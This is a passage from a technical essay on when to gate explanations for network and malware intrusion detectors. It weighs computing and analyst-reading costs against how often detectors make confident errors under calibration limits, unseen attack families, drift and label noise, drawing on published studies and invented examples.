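| TreeSHAP on a decision tree, in batches (Tolay) | 1.1 ms | 19 minutes |
| One logic-based explanation on XGBoost (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani) | 1–2 ms | 17–33 minutes |
| SHAP on XGBoost (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani) | 30–34 ms | 8–9 hours |
| TreeSHAP on a random forest, in batches (Tolay) | 140 ms | 39 hours |
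| Local language model (Houssel and colleagues) | 4–6 s | 46–69 days |

### How many events fall in the band

A gate's saving also depends on how often the detector's predictions are uncertain. Tolay's band from 0.40 to 0.60 selected less than 0.5% of events on the balanced test. In the cloud pipeline of Ali and colleagues, the share was 3.6% for network events and either 15% or 47% for host events, depending on the floor. The next table applies those shares to a million events, assuming one computer generates the explanations.

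| Share explained | XGBoost, TreeSHAP | Random forest, TreeSHAP | Language model, 4 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 seconds | 12 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 3.6% | 10 seconds | 1.4 hours | 1.6 days |
| 15% | 44 seconds | 5.8 hours | 6.9 days |
| 47% | 2.3 minutes | 18 hours | 22 days |
| 100% | 4.9 minutes | 39 hours | 46 days |

If a million events arrive every day, the local language model can explain at most 21,600 of them, or 2.2%. Only the narrowest gate in the table would let it keep up. The random forest can keep up if the gate selects no more than about 60% of events. With XGBoost, even the widest gate saves less than five minutes of computing a day.

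A large percentage saving can be a small sum when there are few calls. Ali and colleagues calculate their saving as the number of avoided calls times the cost per call. Their learned floors cut calls by 59%, which avoids 1,580 calls and saves about $9 at $5.75 per thousand. The same percentage cut would matter far more to an operator with a hundred million events.

### What the 99.9% in VX-One counts

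A first stage can also leave almost everything for the next one. Santillana put a small neural network, VX-One, behind Suricata, an open-source program that checks traffic against rules describing known attacks. The test used more than 52,000 rules and five days of recorded traffic from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset. Santillana reports that 99.9% of each day's traffic fell in a "gray zone".

The 99.9% figure is the rules' miss rate, the share of attack flows that triggered no rule. It doesn't measure how many events would fall in a detector's uncertain band, because Suricata's rules either match or don't, and they give no score. The traffic that matches no rule includes ordinary browsing as well as attacks that nobody has written a rule for.

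The test also put the rules at a disadvantage, because Santillana had rebuilt the traffic from flow records without packet contents, so rules that look for particular contents could not match. Santillana then ran the rules on the original recordings, and the rules still missed at least 97.7% of attack flows on every day that had attacks.

Counting flows makes the rules look worse than counting attacks would, because one flood or port scan can produce thousands of flows. On the Friday, the rules matched 0.45% of the flows in a flooding attack and 0.06% of those in a port scan. But they matched 36 of the 37 flows from an infiltration and the only flow that exploited Heartbleed, a software flaw.

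Sending nearly everything to a second stage is practical if that stage is fast enough. The middle-sized version of VX-One takes about one millisecond per event, so it could process all of Friday's 702,713 flows in 11 minutes, while a language model that needed four seconds per flow would take a month.

### The analyst's time

An explanation takes machine time to compute and a person's time to read. Nobody seems to have measured the reading time directly. *From Hype to ROI* notes that industry figures mostly record how much time passes before an alert is handled, including waiting, and that there is no standard way to measure the work itself. Its own model assumes ten minutes for a low-severity alert: two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. Senior practitioners reviewed these numbers, which are based on experience rather than measurement.

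An explanation's length gives a rough estimate of its reading time. Houssel and colleagues' explanations averaged 460 to 562 tokens, or about 350 to 420 English words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading one takes around a minute and a half, and checking it would take longer. Analysts typically have one to five minutes for an alert. Feature attributions can be long too. On the 5G dataset with 478 features, SHAP listed 59 to 90 features that raised an alert's score, while a single logic-based explanation listed 27 to 41.

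By this estimate, reading an explanation takes about 300,000 times as long as computing one for XGBoost. A gate that keeps the computer's work manageable can therefore still leave analysts with too much to read. If it selected 3.6% of a million daily events, reading the explanations would take about 900 hours a day, which is the work of more than 110 people on eight-hour shifts. Systems avoid this by showing analysts only some of the explanations or by producing them on request. In either case, the number of explanations people read can be limited separately from the number the computer produces.

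An explanation may also save more time than it takes to read. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2023 analyst study of HuntGPT, a system that combines a detector, feature attribution and a chat interface, in which investigation time fell by 37%. They note that the study was limited in scale, and the figure covers the whole system, so how much the explanations contributed is unknown. If explanations did cut a ten-minute investigation by 37%, each would save an analyst 3.7 minutes for about a cent, and withholding one from an alert that the analyst had to investigate anyway would lose more than it saved. If explanations save no time, a gate at least spares the analyst some reading.

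### When a gate is not worth having

A gate saves little computing time with XGBoost and TreeSHAP. Even at a million events a day, a designer can explain every event and decide later what to show. A gate is also pointless if estimating the uncertainty takes as much computing time as the explanation, or if most events fall in the uncertain band.

Small workloads rarely need a gate either, even with a language model. *From Hype to ROI* reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. Explaining all of them would take the local model 7 to 10 minutes, or cost about a dollar at the GPT-4 prices above. Large centres are more likely to need one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes tens of thousands of alerts a day, and explaining 20,000 at four seconds each would occupy one computer for 22 hours.

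A designer with a slow explainer could also change the detector. A gate on Tolay's random forest would have to skip 99.8% of events to match the time XGBoost needs to explain all of them. But XGBoost flagged twice as many benign records, about 2,300 more per million. At ten minutes each, those extra false alarms would take analysts nearly 390 hours, to save 39 hours of computing. In that case it would be cheaper to keep the forest and either add a gate or buy more computers.

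A gate is easiest to justify when a slow method has to cover a large stream of events, as when a language model reviews raw network traffic. The system cannot explain every event, so the designer has to decide which ones to leave unexplained.

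## Which errors does the gate leave unexplained?

Tolay compared five ways of making that decision, from explaining every event to explaining only those that score from 0.40 to 0.60. The table gives the results for XGBoost on the balanced test, where half the records are attacks.

| Policy | Explanations saved | Missed attacks explained |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | 0% | 100% |
| Predicted attacks only | about 51% | 0% |
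| Scores from 0.40 to 0.60 only | over 99.5% | a small fraction |
| Predicted attacks, plus scores from 0.40 to 0.60 | about 51% | the same small fraction |
| Predicted attacks, plus benign verdicts above a low threshold | 23.5% | 94.9% |

XGBoost caught 97.2% of the 163,513 attacks in this test, missing about 4,530, and raised about 750 false alarms. Explaining only predicted attacks covers all the false alarms but none of the missed attacks.

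The uncertain band does little better. Tolay reports that it explains almost none of the true attacks, and it can't explain many because a saving of more than 99.5% leaves fewer than 1,640 explanations for 327,026 records. Even if every explanation went to a missed attack, the band would cover only 36% of all missed attacks. Adding the predicted attacks doesn't help, since none of them are missed attacks. The detector therefore scored most of the missed attacks below 0.40 and confidently classified them as benign.

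### A threshold set on known misses

The fifth policy explains every predicted attack, along with any benign verdict that scores above a second, much lower threshold. To find that threshold, Tolay used a validation set, which is labelled data that played no part in training or in the final test. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the detector on the validation set and collect the attacks that it classified as benign.
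2. Choose a target coverage C, such as 95%.
3. Set the threshold at the (1 − C) quantile of the collected scores.

With a target of 95%, the threshold is the score that 5% of the known misses fall below. For XGBoost, this was 0.0065, so the policy explains even some events that the detector scored as 99% likely to be benign. Every predicted attack also scores above 0.0065, so the policy amounts to an alarm-side trigger with a very low threshold.

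| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 95% coverage | 0.0046 | 0.0106 | 0.0065 |
| Attacks missed, balanced test | 4,550 | 5,010 | 4,530 |
| Missed attacks left unexplained | 170 | 250 | 230 |
| Saving at 95%, balanced test | 15.2% | 22.6% | 23.5% |
| Saving at 90%, balanced test | 28.4% | 31.2% | 32.2% |
| Saving at 95%, natural test | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
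| Saving at 90%, natural test | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The thresholds worked about as well on the test data as on the validation data. With a target of 95%, they covered between 94.9% and 96.2% of the missed attacks on the balanced test. About 230 of the attacks XGBoost missed still scored below 0.0065 and got no explanation.

Each further step in coverage requires many more explanations. At the 95% target, XGBoost's policy explains about 90,500 benign verdicts, of which 4,300, or one in 21, are missed attacks. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 28,600 explanations and reaches 230 more missed attacks, or one for every 124 added explanations.

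### The saving when attacks are rare

The savings almost vanish on the natural test because 95% of its records are attacks, and the policy explains nearly all of those. Working networks have the opposite mix, so neither test shows what an operator would save. The published results are enough to work it out, though. On the balanced test, XGBoost's policy explained 76.5% of all records and 99.9% of attacks, so it must have explained 53.2% of benign records. For a prevalence π,

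share explained = π × 0.999 + (1 − π) × 0.532.

At the natural test's prevalence, the calculated saving is 2.6%, which matches the measured figure. The last row of the next table gives the result of the same method for a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, assuming that the network's benign traffic resembles the dataset's.

| Prevalence | Saving at 95% coverage | Saving at 90% coverage |
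|---|---|---|
| 95% (natural test) | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% (balanced test) | 23.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 64% |

A saving of 47% is respectable, and the random forest's 45% saving would cut about 17 hours from the 39 needed to explain a million events. But hardly any of the remaining explanations would concern an attack that the detector missed. A million events would contain 100 attacks, and XGBoost would miss about three. To cover them at the 95% rate, the policy would explain roughly 527,000 benign verdicts, or 200,000 for each missed attack. Choosing benign verdicts at random would take about 360,000 for each. The threshold discards nearly half of the benign verdicts while keeping most of the missed attacks, but it leaves far too many verdicts for anyone to read.

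### New traffic, old threshold

Tolay's threshold also depends on a large collection of known misses, which operators lack. The validation set contains 2.9 million attacks. If XGBoost missed the same share of them as on the natural test, the calculation used about 82,000 misses. A security team might know of a dozen. With so few, the 5% quantile is roughly the lowest score on the list, and one new case could change it considerably. The list would also omit undiscovered attacks, which may well have scored lower than the known ones.

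Even a large validation set is a poor guide if the traffic changes. Santillana measured how much benign traffic a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of attacks. For XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017, the figure was 0.02% when the training and test data came from the same days, but 100% when they came from different days and the test included a family of attacks absent from training. An explanation gate that used XGBoost's score to cover 95% of the attacks in that second test would have to explain essentially all the traffic. VX-One did better, but would still flag 57% of the benign traffic. Santillana also found that a confidence threshold set on one dataset transferred poorly to another.

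Kisielewicz and colleagues found something similar when they tested ModernBERT on path traversal. Over ten training runs without any examples of this attack, the model scored between 37% and 60% of the path traversal requests below 0.05. An uncertain band from 0.40 to 0.60 would skip all of these. A threshold set on validation misses might catch some, but its 95% target can't be assumed to hold for them, because the data used to set the threshold contained no path traversal either.

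### Why perfect calibration does not close the gap

A perfectly calibrated detector still makes confident errors, and most of the attacks it misses can fall outside the uncertain band. The table shows an invented day of a million events for such a detector, with a threshold of 0.5 and a gate that explains events scoring from 0.40 to 0.60.

| Events | Score | Verdict | Actual attacks | Errors | Explained? |
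|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 | 0.002 | Benign | 1,980 | 1,980 missed attacks | No |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | Benign | 900 | 900 missed attacks | Yes |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | Attack | 7,840 | 160 false alarms | No |

The detector misses 2,880 attacks, and the band covers 900 of them, or 31%.

The gate is still an excellent way to allocate 2,000 explanations, finding 0.45 errors per explanation, compared with 0.02 among the alerts and 0.002 among the confident benign verdicts. But the 1,980 attacks outside the band have the same score as 988,020 harmless events, so a gate that uses only the score would have to explain all 990,000 to be sure of including those attacks.

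The share of missed attacks that the band covers depends heavily on how low ordinary traffic scores. If the large group had a score of 0.0001 and was still perfectly calibrated, it would contain only 99 attacks, and the band would cover 90% of the missed attacks. A narrow band can therefore work well if the detector is both calibrated and very good at recognising harmless events. The difference between 0.002 and 0.0001 looks small on a dashboard, but checking it would take a large sample of low-scoring events with known true labels.

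#### What recalibration can change

Designers often adjust a detector's scores after training, for example by pulling extreme values towards the middle. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied whether this makes it easier to identify a model's mistakes from its scores. They looked at classifiers that can withhold an answer when confidence is low, which involves the same choice as an explanation gate.

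Rabanser and Papernot use a perfect ranking as their benchmark, which places every error ahead of every correct verdict. XGBoost was wrong on 1.6% of the balanced test, so a gate with a perfect ranking could cover all of its errors by explaining 1.6% of the records. With the actual scores, Tolay's policy had to explain 76.5% to cover 95% of the missed attacks. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from a perfect ranking to several sources, including events whose true class is inherently unpredictable, the limits of the model, and events ranked in the wrong order.

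Most common corrections are monotone, meaning they change the scores but keep the events in the same order. They rarely change which events rank as least confident, so Rabanser and Papernot conclude that they do little to close the gap. A gate that explains the 2,000 least confident events will pick mostly the same 2,000 after such a correction. With fixed limits, recalibration does change how many events fall in the band, but a designer could get much the same effect by moving the limits. To catch different errors, the gate needs a score that orders the events differently, such as one that uses more information about each event or several models.

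#### What a calibration test can hide

A detector can also pass an ordinary calibration test while being badly wrong about attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves this for the usual measure, which groups events by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual share of attacks in each group, and averages the gaps over all events. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N events, those misses can add at most m/N to the result. In the invented day above, doubling the number of attacks among the 990,000 low scores would raise the calibration error from zero to only 0.002, but it would reduce the band's coverage of missed attacks from 31% to 19%.

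Biswas also tested three detectors that look for prompt injection, which is text that hides instructions for a language model. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. But their average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was always between 0.99 and 1.00. If missed attacks have an average score of 0.01 or less, at most one in forty can score 0.40 or more, so a band starting at 0.40 would include hardly any of them for explanation.

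On one type of attack, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over attacks alone. The first number is small mainly because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. The second number measures how far attacks score from 1. Even a perfectly calibrated detector gives some attacks low scores, so not all of the 0.907 is miscalibration, though it is far worse than the 0.25 that the detector in the invented example would get.

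### Confident errors in the cloud pipeline

The host-layer results of Ali and colleagues' cloud pipeline, which has a much wider gate, imply a minimum number of confident errors. The pipeline's accuracy on that layer was 70.94%, which means 1,453 errors among 5,000 events. It sent 749 events to the language model and accepted the other 4,251 verdicts as confident. Even if the final verdicts on all 749 were wrong, the remaining 704 errors were among the confident verdicts, so at least 16.5% of those were wrong.

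The true number is probably higher, since the language model presumably got some of its cases right. If half of the 749 were correct, there would be nearly 1,080 confident errors, or one in four. This doesn't necessarily mean the detector was overconfident, because the learned floor on this layer accepts verdicts with confidence as low as 0.66.

Ali and colleagues also report each layer's precision (the share of attack verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught). These figures and the accuracy together determine the number of missed attacks and false alarms. The minimums in the table assume that events in the review bucket count as benign, as the pipeline's decision rule implies.

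| | Network | Host | Hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 63 | 677 | 128 |
| Uncertain events not labelled attack | 3 | 364 | 181 |
| Minimum number of confident missed attacks | 60 | 313 | 0 |
| False alarms | 36 | 776 | 18 |
| Uncertain events labelled attack | 175 | 385 | 1 |
| Minimum number of confident false alarms | 0 | 391 | 17 |

The network layer is the most accurate of the three, with 98.02% of its verdicts correct, but nearly all of its remaining missed attacks are confident ones. The language model labelled all but three of the uncertain network events as attacks, so at most three of the 63 missed attacks can have come from that group. The other 60 or more never reached the language model. (The detector alone may have missed more attacks among the uncertain events, which the language model then caught.)

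On the hypervisor layer, all 128 missed attacks could in principle be among the 181 events in the review bucket, where an analyst might still find them, so the figures don't establish a minimum number of missed attacks outside it. The figures also can't show how a narrower band would have performed on any layer, except that it would have selected fewer of the errors than the floor did.

### A detector whose errors are mostly uncertain

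Some detectors do make most of their mistakes when they are unsure. Al-Masri (2025), in *Deciding When Not to Decide*, describes NeutroSENSE, a system for IoT networks that averages the probabilities from a random forest, an XGBoost model and a logistic regression. It sorts events into eight classes, namely normal traffic and seven kinds of attack. Its measure of uncertainty is based on entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes:

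I = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₈ ln p₈) / ln 8.

I is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all eight are equally likely. Al-Masri describes it only as normalised entropy, which for eight classes usually means dividing by ln 8. Wrong verdicts had an average I of 0.62, compared with 0.24 for correct ones. NeutroSENSE flagged more than 12,000 events for human review because their I was above 0.4.

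Al-Masri does not report what share of all errors fell among the flagged events, but a minimum can be calculated from the accuracy figures. The system was right on 97.31% of all events and about 99.8% of those it did not flag. Errors therefore made up 2.69% of all events, and unflagged events contributed at most about 0.2 percentage points of that. A gate that explained only the flagged events would have covered more than nine in ten errors.

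The system faced an easier test than it would on a working network. Al-Masri had balanced the data behind these figures with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare classes by blending real ones. The test events came from the same enlarged collection as the training events, so few can have been unlike anything in training. The errors also include cases where the system mistook one kind of attack for another, which would still have raised an alert.

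The flag also differs from a band around 0.5. If the probability is split evenly between normal traffic and one kind of attack, I is only 0.33, so NeutroSENSE would not flag the event. A two-class detector would give the same event a score of 0.5, at the centre of the band. The flagged events are those where the probability is spread more widely, perhaps because the three models gave different predictions or because the logistic regression, which was right only 81% of the time on separate data, rarely gave any class a high probability. The result is good evidence that errors can cluster among uncertain events, but it doesn't show that a band from 0.40 to 0.60 would contain them.

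A band can also include nearly every case. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) describes a system that examines snapshots of a computer's memory for signs of malware and sends those scoring from 0.40 up to 0.65 to a reviewer. Of 43 snapshots, 41 fell in that range and the system classed the other two as unknown anomalies, so it reached no firm verdict on any of them. Turning off all its other uncertainty checks made almost no difference. An explanation gate with the same limits would cover nearly every error this system could make and avoid about 5% of the explanations. Tolay's band has a similar lower limit but selected less than 0.5% of the events, because XGBoost scored nearly all of them close to 0 or 1.

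## Why are detectors confidently wrong?

A detector scores every event, and the score can be extreme even if the event is unlike anything in the training data. This is a problem for a narrow band, which would work well if the detector gave extreme scores only to events it had learned to recognise.

Bayes' rule shows why. If attacks and benign events are equally common, an ideal detector gives an event x the score

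score = P(x | attack) / [P(x | attack) + P(x | benign)],

where P(x | attack) is the probability that an attack looks like x. Suppose that one attack in a billion looks like x, and one benign event in ten million. The score is then 1/101, or about 0.01, so the detector classifies the event as benign with 99% confidence. Yet the event would be extraordinary in either class. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the score, however small they both are.

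Detectors built from decision trees have a cruder version of the same problem. Each tree sorts events by tests such as "more than 5 megabytes downloaded", so a 500-megabyte download can land in the same leaf as a 6-megabyte one and get the same score.

### New activity that resembles something familiar

*Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (Saleem, Islam and Islam, 2026) tests what happens when traffic belongs to none of the known classes. It uses recordings from Tor, I2P, FreeNet and ZeroNet, four networks that hide who is communicating with whom. The models identify the service in use, such as browsing, chat or email, and don't detect attacks.

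For each test, Saleem and colleagues left one service out of the training data and mixed its traffic into the test data. They trained random forests and XGBoost models, and used a validation set to calibrate the probabilities and choose a rejection threshold. In one condition, the models had to pick a known service for every flow. In the other, they could reject flows with confidence below the threshold. The table lists the services that the models most often mistook for a particular known one.

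| Network | Service left out | Most common label | Share with that label | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroNet | Audio | Chat | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| FreeNet | Video | Browsing | 88.1% | 97.95% |
| ZeroNet | Peer-to-peer | Audio | 84.4% | 92.8% |
| I2P | Peer-to-peer | File transfer | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| Tor | Peer-to-peer | Video | 54.5% | 67.6% |
| Tor | Internet calls | Chat | 40.4% | 67.8% |

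The models were slightly more confident about the unknown FreeNet traffic than about the services they had trained on, for which confidence averaged 97.75%. On I2P the averages were 92.9% for unknown traffic and 92.3% for known traffic. A confidence threshold can't separate two groups that have nearly the same confidence. (The averages for unknown traffic match those of the services in the table, so they probably describe the worst cases rather than every service left out.)

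Rejection therefore did little on these networks. Saleem and colleagues measured its effect by macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. On I2P, XGBoost's macro-F1 fell from 88.8% to 46.1% when unknown traffic appeared, and rejection recovered none of it. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because a model that must choose a known service gets every unknown flow wrong. On Tor, rejection raised XGBoost's macro-F1 from 56.4% to 64.9%.

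Rejection may have worked better on Tor because the models were generally less confident there. Their confidence averaged only 81% on known Tor traffic, and XGBoost's macro-F1 was 78.5% even without unknown services. FreeNet's known services were easier to tell apart, so the models learned sharp boundaries between them. Video fell well inside the boundary for browsing, presumably because both involve large downloads.

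An intrusion detector makes the same mistake when an unfamiliar attack looks more like benign traffic than like any known attack, as when an intruder copies files over an ordinary encrypted web connection.

### Attack families missing from the training data

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured how often detectors miss whole families of attacks for this reason. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). Zaro chose each detector's threshold so that 1% of a set of benign flows scored above it. Zaro then retrained the detectors six times, each time leaving out one attack family and testing them on it. The table gives averages over five runs with different random samples.

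| Attacks detected | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Unseen DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Unseen botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
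| Unseen web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the unseen families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

DoS attacks overwhelm a service from one computer, and DDoS attacks do so from many. Every detector caught DDoS after training on DoS, probably because the two produce similar traffic. However, the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS after training on DDoS. The last two families had only 221 and 32 test flows per run, so their figures are rough.

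The pattern recurred on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although the tree-based detectors did better there. On unseen families, the random forest averaged 83.3%, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%.

Zaro gives detection rates rather than individual scores, but the detectors were probably confident when they missed attacks. Each missed flow scored lower than the most suspicious 1% of benign traffic. Because these detectors separate familiar attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, the thresholds were probably well below 0.40. Kisielewicz and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since many of the path traversal requests they left out of training scored close to 0.

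Zaro also tried flagging flows when the detector had low confidence that they were benign. For this test, the random forest and XGBoost had a separate class for each known attack family. Average detection of unseen families fell to 67.0% for the random forest and rose to 52.7% for XGBoost. Neither model caught more than about 28% of port scans or web attacks.

The scores still contained some information about the unseen attacks. With XGBoost, an unseen port scan scored higher than a randomly chosen benign flow about 95% of the time, but only 10% of port scans scored above the threshold. Most scored higher than typical traffic but lower than the most suspicious-looking 1% of it. A lower threshold would catch more port scans but also flag many more benign flows.

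Sometimes the scores contain even less information. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) left both botnet and infiltration traffic out of the training data from CIC-IDS2017. A random forest and LightGBM, another tree-based detector, caught none of the 159 flows, and the forest tended to score them lower than benign traffic. The weighted F1 score still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

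Zaro's random forest caught 94% of unseen botnet flows in a different version of the same dataset. The decision threshold and the set of missing families also differed, so a detection rate for an unseen family depends on much more than the type of detector.

### Probabilities that are too extreme

Training can also make a detector overconfident about familiar classes. Many detectors learn by minimising log loss, which is −ln(p) for each training event, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss for that event by 90%. A flexible model that already classifies every training event correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by making its scores more extreme, even if they become less accurate on new events.

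A neural network's last step, softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to one. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023) warn that people often misread these probabilities as a measure of how reliable the network's predictions are, though they don't properly account for gaps in its training data.

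Temperature scaling is a common correction. It converts a score s to log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts the result back:

z = ln[s / (1 − s)],

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. That is right if 87.5% of the validation events that scored 0.98 were attacks. But the correction uses only the score, so it also gives 0.875 to every future event that scores 0.98, including unfamiliar benign software that the detector always mistakes for malware.

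Even a change in how common attacks are can make a detector miscalibrated. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the events are attacks. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, only about 0.5% of the events it scores 0.98 are attacks, even if attacks and benign events each look exactly as they did before.

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) studied both familiar and changed data. Their detector averages the probabilities from LightGBM and ten neural networks. They trained it on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 and accepted only verdicts that were confident enough.

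On programs from the same collection, calibration reduced the number of wrong verdicts accepted from 147 to 96, and the number of correct verdicts accepted by less than half a percent. This is consistent with Rabanser and Papernot's finding about calibration that keeps events in the same order. Yumlembam and colleagues calibrated LightGBM and the neural networks separately before averaging their outputs, which can change the order, and then chose a new threshold.

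They next tested the calibrated detector on a collection that focuses on packed programs. Packing compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, and both malware authors and legitimate companies use it. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 72%. The detector classified 84% of the benign programs as malware, which accounted for 85,881 of its 87,881 errors. It missed about 1% of the malware.

### Drift, copies and faulty labels

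Traffic and software also change gradually, which researchers call drift. A detector trained on older data can still be accurate. Yumlembam and colleagues' detector, whose training data ended in 2018, was 99.2% accurate on another collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found much worse drift in Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for 400 new apps. Over 30 months, every detector's F1 score still fell, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. On three older datasets, performance mostly held steady or improved.

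They also measured whether the detectors remained less confident about their mistakes, using the probability that a wrong verdict has higher uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability fell for 13 of the 16 confidence measures in the main test, in one case from 0.62 to 0.48. On one of the older datasets, it fell from 0.76 to 0.46 while a detector's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have seen the detector improving.

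The most confident verdicts were sometimes wrong more often than verdicts overall. DRMD, the detector with the highest F1 score, was wrong on 13.0% of the 1% of verdicts it was most confident in, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% over all apps. CADE, a 2021 method, looks for drift by measuring how far an app lies from the centre of each known class. Among the 1% of apps closest to a centre, 16.8% of the verdicts were wrong, so many misclassified apps looked like typical members of the wrong class.

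Duplicate records can hide such problems before a detector goes into use. Zaro found that 384,746 of 2.1 million flows in CIC-IDS2017 were exact copies of others. If a detector has memorised records that also appear in the validation and test data, its high confidence will look justified during both calibration and testing.

Removing exact copies doesn't remove near-copies, such as flows from the same attack session. Zaro therefore also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. The 1D-CNN's detection rate for known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, while the two tree-based detectors stayed above 99%. The detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of later benign flows instead of the intended 1%.

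Wrong labels are harder to find. If someone labels an attack as benign, training pushes the scores of similar attacks towards 0, and a test set with the same mistake counts those scores as correct. Zaro's check for identical records with different labels removed only 28 flows from the corrected dataset, but the check can't find an attack that has the wrong label every time it appears.

Antivirus programs can disagree about whether an app is malware. Herzog and colleagues count an app as malware if at least two programs flag it, and leave out apps that only one flags. They note that these verdicts can change over time. Some apparent errors may therefore be cases where the detector was right and the label was wrong.

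### Attackers can choose what scores as benign

Attackers who can find out which attacks go undetected have reason to repeat those and abandon the rest. A detector that catches 99% of attacks in a test may then catch far fewer in use, because attackers now mostly use the kinds it misses.

This selection also makes the scores poorly calibrated. Suppose 100,000 daily events score 0.001 and, as calibration requires, 100 of them are attacks. If attackers add 900 attacks with the same score, about 1% of the events are attacks, ten times the share the score implies. Explaining only uncertain events gives attackers another reason to prefer activity that looks clearly benign, because activity near the threshold may attract attention.

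The argument that this can happen is stronger than the evidence of how often it does. Zaro altered the records of known attacks to lower their scores. With only limited changes to features that an attacker can influence, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks. Much larger changes reduced detection to 18.7% for the 1D-CNN but left the tree-based detectors above 99%. On this dataset, new attack families were a bigger threat to tree-based detectors than disguised old ones. However, Zaro altered records rather than real traffic, and many of the altered records were internally inconsistent.

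Yumlembam and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, but they cite earlier work in which altered malware defeated classifiers that used uncertainty estimates. Attackers can try to keep the uncertainty estimate low as well as evade detection.

### Ambiguous events and unfamiliar events

A score near 0.5 can mean that an event is ambiguous. The two-packet flow on port 21 might come from a password guesser or a backup script, and the flow record may not contain enough information to tell which. More training examples would not add the missing information, whereas relevant examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

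Talpini and colleagues give a formula that separates the two. Several models score the same event, and entropy measures how undecided each of them is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0 for a score of 0 or 1. Then

H(average score) = average H of the models + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right measures ambiguity, and the second measures epistemic uncertainty. Four invented events show how they differ.

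| Scores from four models | Average score | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

A band from 0.40 to 0.60 selects the first two events without distinguishing between them. It excludes the third, although one model puts the probability of an attack close to 1. Al-Masri uses the entropy of an averaged prediction as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but this entropy measures total uncertainty, which is identical for the first two events. If the fourth event is an attack, neither measure will reveal it.

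Zaro's repeated runs suggest when disagreement between models would help. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Comparing each model's scores across runs would probably have shown disagreement on many of those attacks. But the 1D-CNN missed all the unseen password guessing in all five runs, so its versions may have agreed on the wrong answer.

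The table sets out what each measure can be expected to pick up.

| Cause of the error | Score near 0.5 | Disagreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information in the event | Usually | Rarely |
| New activity that closely resembles a known class | Rarely | Rarely |
| Unfamiliar attack family | Sometimes | Often, unless the models fail alike |
| Overconfident training | Rarely | Sometimes |
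| Drift | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Consistently wrong labels | Rarely | Rarely, because the models share the labels |
| An attacker's choice of benign-looking activity | Rarely | Only if the attacker has not allowed for it |

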